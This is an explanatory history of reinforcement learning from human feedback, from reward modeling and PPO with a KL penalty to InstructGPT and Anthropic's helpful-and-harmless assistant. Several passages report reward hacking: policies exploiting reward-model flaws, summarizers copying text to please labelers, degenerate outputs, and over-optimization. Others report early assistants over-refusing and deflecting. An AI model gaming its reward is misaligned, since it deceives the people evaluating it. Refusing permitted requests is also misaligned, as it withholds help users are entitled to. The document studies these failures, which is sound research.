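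Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would accumulate. If an assistant misses a flaw, the next system may learn to produce it and may then help judge a third system. The person and her assistants may also forget to check some aspect of the result, which leaves the new system free to change that aspect in undesirable ways.

They also listed five obstacles to scaling up the basic method:

- People may not be able to provide enough feedback at an affordable cost.
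- The reward model may be wrong about situations that it hasn't seen.
- The policy may find loopholes in the reward model or interfere with the process that computes the reward.
- Some outcomes are too harmful to allow even once, so the system must learn to avoid them without trying them.
- The policy may behave badly even if the reward model is correct, because training has not worked properly.

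They thought the loopholes might be the greatest weakness of reward modeling. The first remedy they proposed was collecting feedback online, based on the results from 2017 and 2018. They also suggested nine others, including training on deliberately difficult cases and having the reward model estimate its own uncertainty, but described all of these as directions for research.

Leike and colleagues wrote that success was not guaranteed, and that the research would show whether reward modeling could scale. They limited the problem to one system and one user, and set aside how to combine the preferences of people who disagree, though they called that question obviously important.

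## From games and robots to text, 2012 to 2020

By 2018, when Leike and colleagues asked whether reward modeling could scale, other researchers had been training language systems on people's judgments for several years. In their work on dialogue, translation and summaries, they met problems that had mostly not shown up in games and simulated robots, such as careless raters and automatic metrics that gave high scores to bad writing. OpenAI drew on these researchers' ideas and its own 2017 algorithm in its language work of 2019 and 2020.

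### Dialogue

A program that talks to people must choose what kind of thing to say at each turn. Researchers had used reinforcement learning for this since the 1990s, which required a reward. One scheme, PARADISE, estimated a user's satisfaction as a weighted sum of task success and penalties for problems such as a long conversation. Critics objected that the weighted sum had no theoretical or experimental basis, and that a program can't always detect whether the task succeeded.

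At the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, Meguro, Higashinaka and colleagues wanted to build a program that is a good listener in conversations without a task. They collected many conversations and users' satisfaction ratings, then trained the program to choose its turns to satisfy users.

In *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012) fitted a reward function to pairwise preferences between whole conversations. They calculated these preferences from annotators' ratings, counting one conversation as better than another if it was rated higher. Plain inverse reinforcement learning would have imitated the bad conversations along with the good ones.

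This work appeared in the same year as APRIL and used a similar approach, learning a reward from judgments of whole trajectories. It was an early use of preference-based reward learning in language, but the program only controlled the course of a conversation, which is a much smaller problem than writing every word.

### Automatic scores

For systems that do write every word, the usual training method was imitation, in which the model is given the start of a correct text and learns to predict the next word. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) described two faults in this method. The first, called exposure bias, is that the model always continues from correct words during training but has to continue from its own words in use, so one early mistake can lead it into contexts that were not in its training data. The second is that training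 scores the model word by word, while people care about the whole text.

To fix this, they had the model write a complete text and used an automatic score of that text as the reward. The standard score was BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries. Both count the words and short phrases a text shares with a reference text written by a person.

A model that starts with random settings would almost never write a sentence worth rewarding, because it has thousands of words to choose from at every step. Ranzato and colleagues therefore began with a model trained to imitate examples and gradually let it depart from them.

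Automatic scores take very little computation, but they can easily rate a false sentence above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "The mayor resigned after the vote." The sentence "The mayor never resigned after the vote" gets an excellent score because it contains every word of the reference. "The city's leader stepped down following the ballot" is correct but scores poorly because it shares only the word "the".

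Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, compared ROUGE scores with existing human ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that can rank different summaries of the same article. ROUGE does this poorly, although it ranks whole systems well because its errors average out over many articles. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was below 0.3, and only about 40 percent of the summaries with good ROUGE scores also had good human ratings.

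Training made this worse, because a model rewarded for ROUGE learns to raise its ROUGE score. Romain Paulus and colleagues had warned in 2017 that optimizing a single metric like ROUGE can make summaries worse. This is reward hacking, as in the example of the table-cleaning robot, but here the reward was a formula that researchers had trusted for over a decade.

### Translation from ratings

Translation seemed a good place to use people's judgments instead, because millions of people use translation programs and some of them would click on a rating. From 2016 on, Artem Sokolov, Julia Kreutzer, Stefan Riezler and colleagues at Heidelberg University studied how a program could learn when it gets only one rating for each translation it shows, with no correct translation and no ratings of alternatives. They called this bandit feedback, after the same slot machines as in dueling bandits. The program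 samples a translation and makes it more likely in proportion to its rating, much as COACH did with praise.

Most of the early experiments used simulated ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) tried to simulate human ratings realistically by making them coarse, inconsistent, and sometimes too harsh or too generous. The translation system improved despite these flaws. It learned with advantage actor-critic, the algorithm Christiano and colleagues used for Atari games at about the same time.

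In their July 2017 abstract, Nguyen and colleagues also used the phrase that later became the field's name, calling translation a natural candidate for "reinforcement learning from human feedback".

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) reported the first trial with real users, a failed attempt to learn from shoppers' five-star ratings in eBay's logs. Nguyen's simulated ratings were also noisy, but they still depended on the quality of the translation, while a careless shopper's ratings may depend on it much less.

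Another kind of feedback from eBay did work. Some users searched in one language for products listed in another, and their next actions indirectly showed whether the translation had helped them. Like the clicks Joachims used in 2002, these signals came from people using search for their own purposes. Training on them improved both the search results and the standard translation scores.

The Heidelberg group then asked whether the problem was the rating format or the people doing the rating. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, they collected five-point ratings and pairwise comparisons of translations under controlled conditions. The two were about equally reliable, and ratings were easier to learn from once the researchers had adjusted for strict and lenient raters. A reward model fitted to ratings of only 800 translations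 improved the translation system by more than one BLEU point. This is evidence against a general rule that comparisons are better than ratings, and for text, at least, how carefully people judge may matter more than whether they rate or compare.

### The KL penalty

A language model trained to maximize a reward can lose its ability to write coherent text. If exclamation marks raise the score slightly, the model may produce nothing else. Researchers needed a way to improve a model without losing what it had learned from human text.

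In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues used a method from control theory called KL control. They started with models that had learned to compose melodies by imitation, then trained them to maximize a reward for following rules of music theory, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Emanuel Todorov and others had developed KL control for general control problems from 2007 on. In 2019 Jaques and colleagues applied it to dialogue, with rewards inferred from how people reacted to a chat program.

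KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Let $\pi(y|x)$ be the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ be the same probability under the original model. The divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of their ratio:

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

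It is zero if the two models behave identically. With $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score, training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This became the standard objective for training language models with RLHF.

Suppose a model can summarize a post in two ways. The original model would write the first, a plain summary, 20 percent of the time. It would write the second, a strange text that the reward model overrates, 0.1 percent of the time. A policy that always writes the plain summary has a divergence from the original model of $\ln(1/0.2)$, or 1.61. A policy that always writes the strange text has a divergence of $\ln(1/0.001)$, or 6.91.

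| | Plain summary | Strange summary |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 2 | 3 |
| Score minus penalty, $\beta = 0.1$ | 1.84 | 2.31 |
| Score minus penalty, $\beta = 0.5$ | 1.20 | −0.45 |

The strange summary scores higher with no penalty or with a $\beta$ of 0.1, but the plain one scores higher when $\beta$ is above about 0.19.

The best policy doesn't always write the same summary, however. It has the form

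$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

so it starts from the original model's probabilities and raises those of high-scoring answers. In the example, with $\beta$ at 0.5, it writes the plain summary 27 times as often as the strange one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it writes the strange one about 110 times as often.

The penalty depends only on how unusual an answer is for the original model. It penalizes an excellent summary that the model would rarely have written as much as an equally unusual one that exploits a flaw in the reward model, so a high $\beta$ discourages both.

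### PPO's clipped update

The developer also needs an algorithm that can optimize the objective without breaking the model during training. Most early RLHF work on language used PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*.

For PPO, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action. The model writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and a second network, the value function, estimates how well each answer was going at every token. This gives an advantage $\hat{A}$ for each token, which is positive if the answer went better than expected after it. The program then adjusts the policy several times on the same batch. Let $q$ be the token's probability under the adjusted policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. PPO maximizes the average of

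$$\min\big(q\,\hat{A},\;\; \text{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

The clip function replaces any $q$ outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. A common choice for $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

Suppose a token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13, so $q$ is 1.3. If its advantage is +1, the two terms are 1.3 and 1.2, and PPO uses the smaller. Raising the probability further would not increase that value, so PPO stops pushing it up. If the advantage is −1, the terms are −1.3 and −1.2, and the smaller is −1.3. Here a bad choice has accidentally become more likely, and PPO still pushes its probability down at full strength. Using the smaller term is deliberately pessimistic, because it limits the credit for a helpful change but counts a harmful one in full.

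TRPO, which Christiano and colleagues had used for robots, also keeps updates small, but it needs a lot of computation to calculate how the policy curves around its current settings. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that clipping achieves roughly the same effect without these calculations.

PPO's clip and the KL penalty both hold the policy back, but they measure change from different models. The clip compares the policy with its own version from just before the current batch of updates, so a token's probability can still rise by 20 percent in each of ten batches and end up about six times as high. The KL penalty always compares the policy with the original model, so it keeps growing as the policy moves further away.

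### A reward learned from ratings of summaries

By 2019, researchers had reason to distrust ROUGE and had a method for replacing it. Most of Böhm's colleagues worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where Fürnkranz and Akrour had also worked on preferences. In 2018, some of Böhm's colleagues published APRIL, an interactive summarizer that combined preference learning with reinforcement learning and had the same name as Akrour's algorithm.

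Böhm and colleagues fitted a reward model to the 2,500 rated summaries. Its inputs were an article and a summary, with no reference text. They trained it either to predict the ratings directly or on pairwise comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula with the cross-entropy loss. The five ratings for each article yielded up to ten comparisons. Training on comparisons worked slightly better. The best model's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with human ratings, and 56 percent of the summaries it identified as good really were.

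They then used it to train systems that summarize news. In the cleanest test, they trained the same system once on ROUGE and once on the learned reward, changing nothing else. Three people rated the summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3. The version trained on ROUGE averaged 1.75, and the one trained on the learned reward averaged 2.20. The learned-reward version wrote the better summary for 75 percent of the articles, and the ROUGE version for 15 percent.

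In another test, five people compared three systems that copy sentences from the article. The system with the highest ROUGE scores got the lowest ratings, partly because it sometimes copied the same sentence twice. The system with the learned reward did best, but it also received a hand-set bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences, so its result can't be attributed to the learned reward alone.

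These samples are small, though they agree with each other. The reward also trained only the part that selects sentences. In the system that rephrased those sentences, a separate network did the writing and could still get facts wrong. One article reported that the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, arrived late for a workout. The summary attributed the promise to Mayweather.

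### Fine-tuning a large language model

In the same month, September 2019, OpenAI published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), which used the reward to train the whole language model. It started from GPT-2, a model with 774 million adjustable weights that had learned to predict text from the web. Christiano and Amodei were again co-authors. The team wanted to apply reward learning to language because people express complicated values in words, and because several proposals for supervising advanced AI depend on people and machines talking to each other.

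A labeler saw a text with four possible continuations and picked the best. Reading the text took most of the time, so offering four options gave more information for little extra effort. The reward model predicted each choice with Luce's formula, using $e^r$ as the score of each option. PPO then trained the policy on the reward model's output minus the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the policy produced strings such as "easily easily easily!", which the reward model scored highly.

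Two of the four tasks were about style. The model continued passages from novels, and labelers chose the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. People preferred the model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original 88 percent of the time for happiness and 86 percent for description. Using four times as many choices made no clear difference. On the happiness task, people also preferred it, 77 percent to 23, to a model trained with an automatic classifier of positive product reviews. GPT-2 had probably learned a great deal about mood already, so it needed only a few thousand choices to learn which mood to produce.

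### The summarizer that learned to copy

The other two tasks were summarizing news articles and posts on Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). With 60,000 choices for each task, the results looked very strong. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones 96 percent of the time on Reddit and 84 percent on news.

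Ziegler and colleagues were rightly suspicious of these figures. The model mostly copied, taking 71 percent of its sentences whole from the source text on Reddit and 98 percent on news. It copied with some skill, for example by skipping greetings such as "hi" at the start of a post, but labelers slightly preferred a simpler method that copies the first three sentences of the text.

There are two explanations, and both may be true. The first is that copied sentences are usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each task, and found that 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries contained only claims supported by the source, compared with six on each task for the original model. They had told labelers to reject false statements but had said nothing against copying, so copying was a safe way to meet the instructions. But this doesn't explain why labelers liked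 copied sentences so much better than summaries written by people. The second explanation is that some labelers may have judged summaries mainly by whether the sentences appeared in the text, which is quick to check.

The labelers and researchers had somewhat different preferences. Two researchers picked the same best option out of four about 60 percent of the time, while a labeler and a researcher agreed between 38 and 46 percent of the time. Random choices would agree 25 percent of the time. The reward model had learned what the labelers rewarded, as the one for the robot hand had in 2017.

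With online collection, labelers worked while the model trained, so the reward model might already have learned from a careless worker's answers by the time anyone noticed. A fault in any part of the system also stopped the rest. On style tasks, comparisons of the original model's text collected before training worked as well as comparisons collected during it. For Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the model trained on comparisons collected during training (the paper gives both 64 and 71 percent), though the researchers warned that single runs vary a lot. They decided to collect future judgments in large batches and check them before training.

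Another run failed because a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the model got the highest reward for the text people liked least. That alone would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the model writing natural language. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop a run, like the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to halt the line.

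The accident shows unusually clearly that the reward model had learned some of what people dislike. It also shows that a good reward model and a fluent language model are not enough for safety, because together they are just as capable of producing the worst text as the best.

### Summaries people preferred

A year later, most of the same team tried again on Reddit posts and changed how they worked with human labelers as much as they changed the models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared many summaries themselves and argued about their disagreements before writing instructions for others. New labelers went through paid training that showed them what the researchers had chosen and why. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours or on video calls. The researchers kept checking how often labelers agreed with them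 and dismissed the weakest.

Labelers also had to write down what they thought a summary meant before they saw the post. This exposed vague summaries, which are easy to understand for someone who has already read the post. Labelers then recorded on a nine-point scale which of two summaries was better and how sure they were.

| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the main policies (weights) | 774 million | 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
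| Human judgments | Up to 60,000 choices among four per task | 64,832 comparisons of two |
| When people judged | Mostly during training | In batches between training runs |
| Labelers agreed with researchers | 38–46% (chance: 25%) | 77% (chance: 50%) |
| Researchers agreed with each other | About 60% | 73% |
| Preferred to human-written Reddit summaries | 96% | About 70% (larger model) |

The later model was better, even though its percentage in the last row is lower. The two percentages don't measure the same thing, because a preference rate depends on who is judging and what they compare. The later model's labelers no longer rated summaries highly just for copying, and the researchers had selected only posts whose human summaries were of a reasonable length. By one measure of overlap, the 6.7-billion-parameter model copied slightly less from the post than a model trained only by imitation.

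In the best-known result, labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large trained by imitation alone. The larger feedback model did better still. Although it had never trained on news summaries, it summarized news articles almost as well as a model that had.

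Some of the feedback models' advantage came from writing longer summaries, which cover more of the post. Correcting for length lowered the larger model's preference rate from about 70 to about 65 percent. Length explained about a third of its lead over the imitation model of the same size.

A more serious limitation is that the imitation models learned from whatever Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to pay their labelers to write an equal amount of good examples and train a model on those, but it was too expensive. The experiment therefore shows that training on careful human judgments works better than imitating careless text, but not that labelers' time is better spent comparing summaries than writing them.

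It is also hard to say which change improved the results over those from 2019. The researchers used larger models, better-trained labelers and filtered posts, and they collected the data in batches. They also started training from a model that had already learned to imitate summaries, and gave the value function its own network. They blamed the earlier failure mainly on the quality of the data, but they never tested the changes to the labeling separately.

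The work took far more resources than the Atari experiments, which had needed only about five hours of judging per game. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the summaries, which is almost two minutes per comparison even if the total was only 2,000 hours. Training the larger policy with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one GPU, a processor used for neural networks, for 320 days.

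The summarization model learned the researchers' preferences. Their stated goal was summaries that were good "according to our judgments", and labelers kept their jobs by agreeing with the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues thought this was acceptable for summaries, where people mostly agree on what is good. For more contested tasks, they wrote, the people a system affects should help define good behavior.

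### When more optimization makes things worse

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how optimizing against a reward model affects the quality of summaries. They trained several policies on the same reward model, varying the amount of optimization with different KL penalties, and asked people to compare the results with the human-written summaries. A little optimization improved the summaries. With more, the reward model predicted further gains, but people liked the results less and less, until the model's predictions were negatively correlated with their preferences.

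The researchers also knew some of the reward model's weaknesses. It rejected summaries that swapped two people's roles in more than 97 percent of cases, but it scored a post's title above the same title written twice in only 58 percent. It also favored longer summaries more than people did. A policy optimized heavily against the reward model can learn to exploit such flaws.

To compare ROUGE with the reward models, the researchers generated many summaries with the imitation model and kept whichever scored highest on each measure. Quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE. Learned rewards thus delay over-optimization and raise peak quality, but they don't prevent over-optimization.

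Doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy in predicting people's choices by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1. In this range, developers could improve the reward model by spending more on computing as well as on labor.

To find out how this affects over-optimization, someone has to measure true quality at many points in many training runs, and asking people each time would cost a fortune. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model that never changed. This "gold" model made the comparisons, smaller reward models learned from them, and policies trained on the smaller ones. The researchers could then compare the score that a policy was chasing with the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

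$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results (this $\beta$ is not the price in the KL penalty). The score rises at first, levels off and then falls. With larger reward models, it peaked later and higher.

In a hypothetical case with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is about 7, and the whole gain is gone by 55. If a larger reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and comes at a divergence of about 20. A fairly small improvement in the reward model therefore lets the policy move much further before the gold score starts to fall.

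In the same experiments, the KL penalty let policies score higher on the smaller reward model at a given distance from the original policy, but it did not measurably improve their gold score at that distance. This suggests that the penalty works much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the result might depend on their settings.

Divergence from the original model is also an imperfect measure of how much a policy has exploited the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had found that PPO diverged much further than generating many summaries and keeping the best, although people liked the summaries from both methods equally at the same reward score. A level of divergence that is safe for one method may therefore not be safe for another.

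A gold model is a neural network of the same general kind as the models it judges, so it may share some of their errors. If both overrate an output, the error counts as a real improvement. The measured curves may therefore overstate how highly people would rate the outputs.

Later work supports the general shape more than the exact formula. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization. Using the language model GPT-4 as the judge, they found the same rise and fall, so removing the reward model did not remove over-optimization. The 2022 formula fitted well, but so did a quadratic curve in $d$. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

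The effect of the amount of human data is less clear. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no rule as clean as the one for model size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes this as a gap and sets out to fill it. With such a rule, anyone paying for annotation could estimate how much further a policy can safely train for each additional comparison.

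## From research models to ChatGPT, 2021 and 2022

The 2020 summarizer did one task, and its developers could define a good summary before hiring anyone to judge one. In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind applied the same method to assistants, which have to handle whatever users ask for. They changed the algorithm very little. Most of the new work was finding realistic requests, called prompts, and deciding what annotators should reward.

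### A general assistant as a test bed

Research on aligning AI with human values had mostly dealt with specialized systems, single techniques or speculation. In December 2021, Askell and colleagues wrote that this had been excusable when nobody had a general and capable system to study, but that large language models had changed the situation. They proposed aligning a general text assistant directly, partly because people can ask it anything, which exposes many kinds of failure. They wanted the assistant to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", and acknowledged that these aims conflict when, for example, a user asks for help building a bomb.

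Their first method required no training. Before each user's message, they inserted 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, totaling about 4,600 words. Language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given, so the models answered in the same manner. They also often avoided harmful behavior, although none of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

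The conversations take up space in the prompt that the user's own text might need. Askell and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the model to give the same probabilities without the conversations as the original gave with them, a method they called context distillation. If the prompt were the numbers from 1 to 63, context distillation would train the model to give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, whereas ordinary training on the list would make it better at continuing a count that had already begun.

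They then tested learning from comparisons against imitating good examples. Comparisons worked much better on tasks where quality varies by degree, such as summarization, but brought little benefit on tasks with only two outcomes, such as writing code that either passes its tests or fails. The paper trained reward models but did not use them for reinforcement learning.

Contractors who compared assistants of different sizes increasingly preferred larger ones up to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), but showed little preference between the 13-billion and 52-billion models. Askell and colleagues doubted that these two models, the largest, were equally capable. The contractors had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. Askell and colleagues suspected that they couldn't see the difference, which would mean that evaluating more capable models required more discerning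 evaluators.

### Answers with sources

In the same month, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, tried to make it easier to judge whether an answer is factually correct. They used versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with up to 175 billion parameters, to answer questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The model could use a text-only web browser to search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. It then wrote an answer with the quoted passages as references.

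GPT-3 could not yet use the browser's commands, so contractors recorded about 6,200 demonstrations by answering questions with the same browser. They also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. At roughly 15 minutes per demonstration and 10 per comparison, this took more than 5,000 hours. Contractors checked only whether a reliable reference supported each claim or it was common knowledge, and did not research whether it was true. This made judgments easier and more consistent, but it rewards a model for choosing references that look convincing, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly.

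Nakano and colleagues used the reward model in two ways. They used it to train a model through reinforcement learning with PPO. They also used it for best-of-64 sampling, in which a model trained only on demonstrations wrote 64 answers and the one with the highest score was kept. People preferred the PPO model to the demonstration-only model 58 percent of the time, and they preferred best-of-64 sampling to the demonstration-only model 68 percent of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than sampling alone.

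The best system therefore used human comparisons but no reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69 percent of the time. Its drawback is the compute needed to write 64 answers to every question, whereas reinforcement learning uses most of its compute during training.

The comparison also depended on how well the researchers had trained the demonstration-only model. When they adjusted the length of its training and the randomness of its answers, much of its initial gap with the PPO model disappeared.

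### InstructGPT's prompts

GPT-3 had learned to predict how a text continues, which is often not what a user wants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments, while InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions, started telling the story.

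OpenAI received real requests from customers who paid for access to its models, but they rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions. OpenAI therefore had labelers write the first prompts and example answers, trained a model on these alone, and released it as a beta in early 2021. The instructions customers typed into that model supplied much of the data for training its successors. OpenAI had notified customers that it might use their instructions this way.

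These prompts differed from the ones researchers had been using. About 57 percent asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18 percent for classification or answers to questions. Public collections of instructions, such as FLAN and T0, consisted largely of tasks that a program can score. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection, but labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN version's 78 percent of the time and to the T0 version's 79 percent of the time.

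### The three stages

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three stages, with a separate set of prompts for each:

| Stage | Prompts | Share from customers | What people provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11% | An example answer to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 80% | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 100% | Nothing |

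In the second stage, a ranking of $K$ answers gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. The labelers' rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs in total, before the researchers dropped ties.

The pairs from one ranking overlap, however. Six independent choices could come out in 64 ways, but there are only 24 ways to rank four answers. Each answer also appears in several pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model saw the same answers so often that it overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by using all the pairs from one prompt in a single update, with the loss

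$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in each pair, and $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs. The fraction inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability again. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps prompts with nine answers from counting six times as much as those with four. It also saves computing, because the program scores each answer once instead of once per pair.

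The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it was used to train a policy with 175 billion. Larger reward models trained less reliably and would have required much more compute during reinforcement learning.

In the third stage, PPO trained the supervised model, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, further on customers' prompts, again with a KL penalty. This made the model worse at several standard tests, so Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the objective:

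$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\ln \pi(x)\big]$$

The new term rewards the policy for continuing to predict GPT-3's original training text well, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. It recovered most of what the 175-billion-parameter model had lost. In these results, each prompt included a few worked examples:

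| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not restore the scores of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even at 100 times the usual strength. One likely reason is that the penalty only restricts the model's answers to customers' prompts, while the pretraining data covers a much wider range of text.

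Reinforcement learning didn't cause all the losses. Without worked examples, GPT-3's score on DROP fell from 27.5 to 15.8 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 15.2 in the final model.

These stages took far less computation than pretraining. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or about 0.1 percent as much, and reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6 percent. These figures don't include the labelers' work.

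### Forty labelers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company, to write the example answers, rank the outputs and judge the final models. It selected them by how often they agreed with researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, how well they answered sensitive prompts, and which cultural groups and topics they felt able to judge. Among the 19 who answered a survey, the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22 percent each) and American (17 percent).

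The labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers in the summarization study had. A second group, which had not taken the screening test or produced any training data, agreed 77.3 percent of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The model had therefore learned more than the preferences particular to the people who trained it, although both groups came from the same two suppliers. Because of the cost, only one person judged most comparisons, so the data rarely showed where labelers disagreed.

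In the best-known result, labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Their preferences measured how well the models did what customers asked. The small model was still less capable in other ways, scoring 56 percent on HellaSwag compared with 79 percent for the large GPT-3.

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. This fell to 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions and good answers. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

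The instructions given to labelers also contributed to the model's faults. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it answered this way because labelers had been told to reward humility about what one knows. Labelers prioritized helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The model therefore usually did what it was told, and when instructed to be biased and offensive, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

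Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of these labelers, of the researchers who instructed them and, through the prompts, of OpenAI's customers. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness at Anthropic

A month after InstructGPT, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 52-billion-parameter assistant on two separate sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for help with any text task and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behavior (red teaming) and chose the more harmful reply.

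| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies, usually 16, according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

The two goals conflicted so sharply that a reward model trained on data for only one did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained on both kinds of data could learn when each goal mattered, and larger models did this better.

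Early assistants still mistakenly recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusing or deflecting is easy to learn and is enough to score very well on harmlessness, while being helpful takes more skill. Crowdworkers made the problem worse by always continuing with the more harmful reply, so the training data contained many examples of bad behavior but few of thoughtful responses to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and advised others to have people choose the better reply. By December 2022, Anthropic had also tried using human comparisons only for helpfulness, in *Constitutional AI*.

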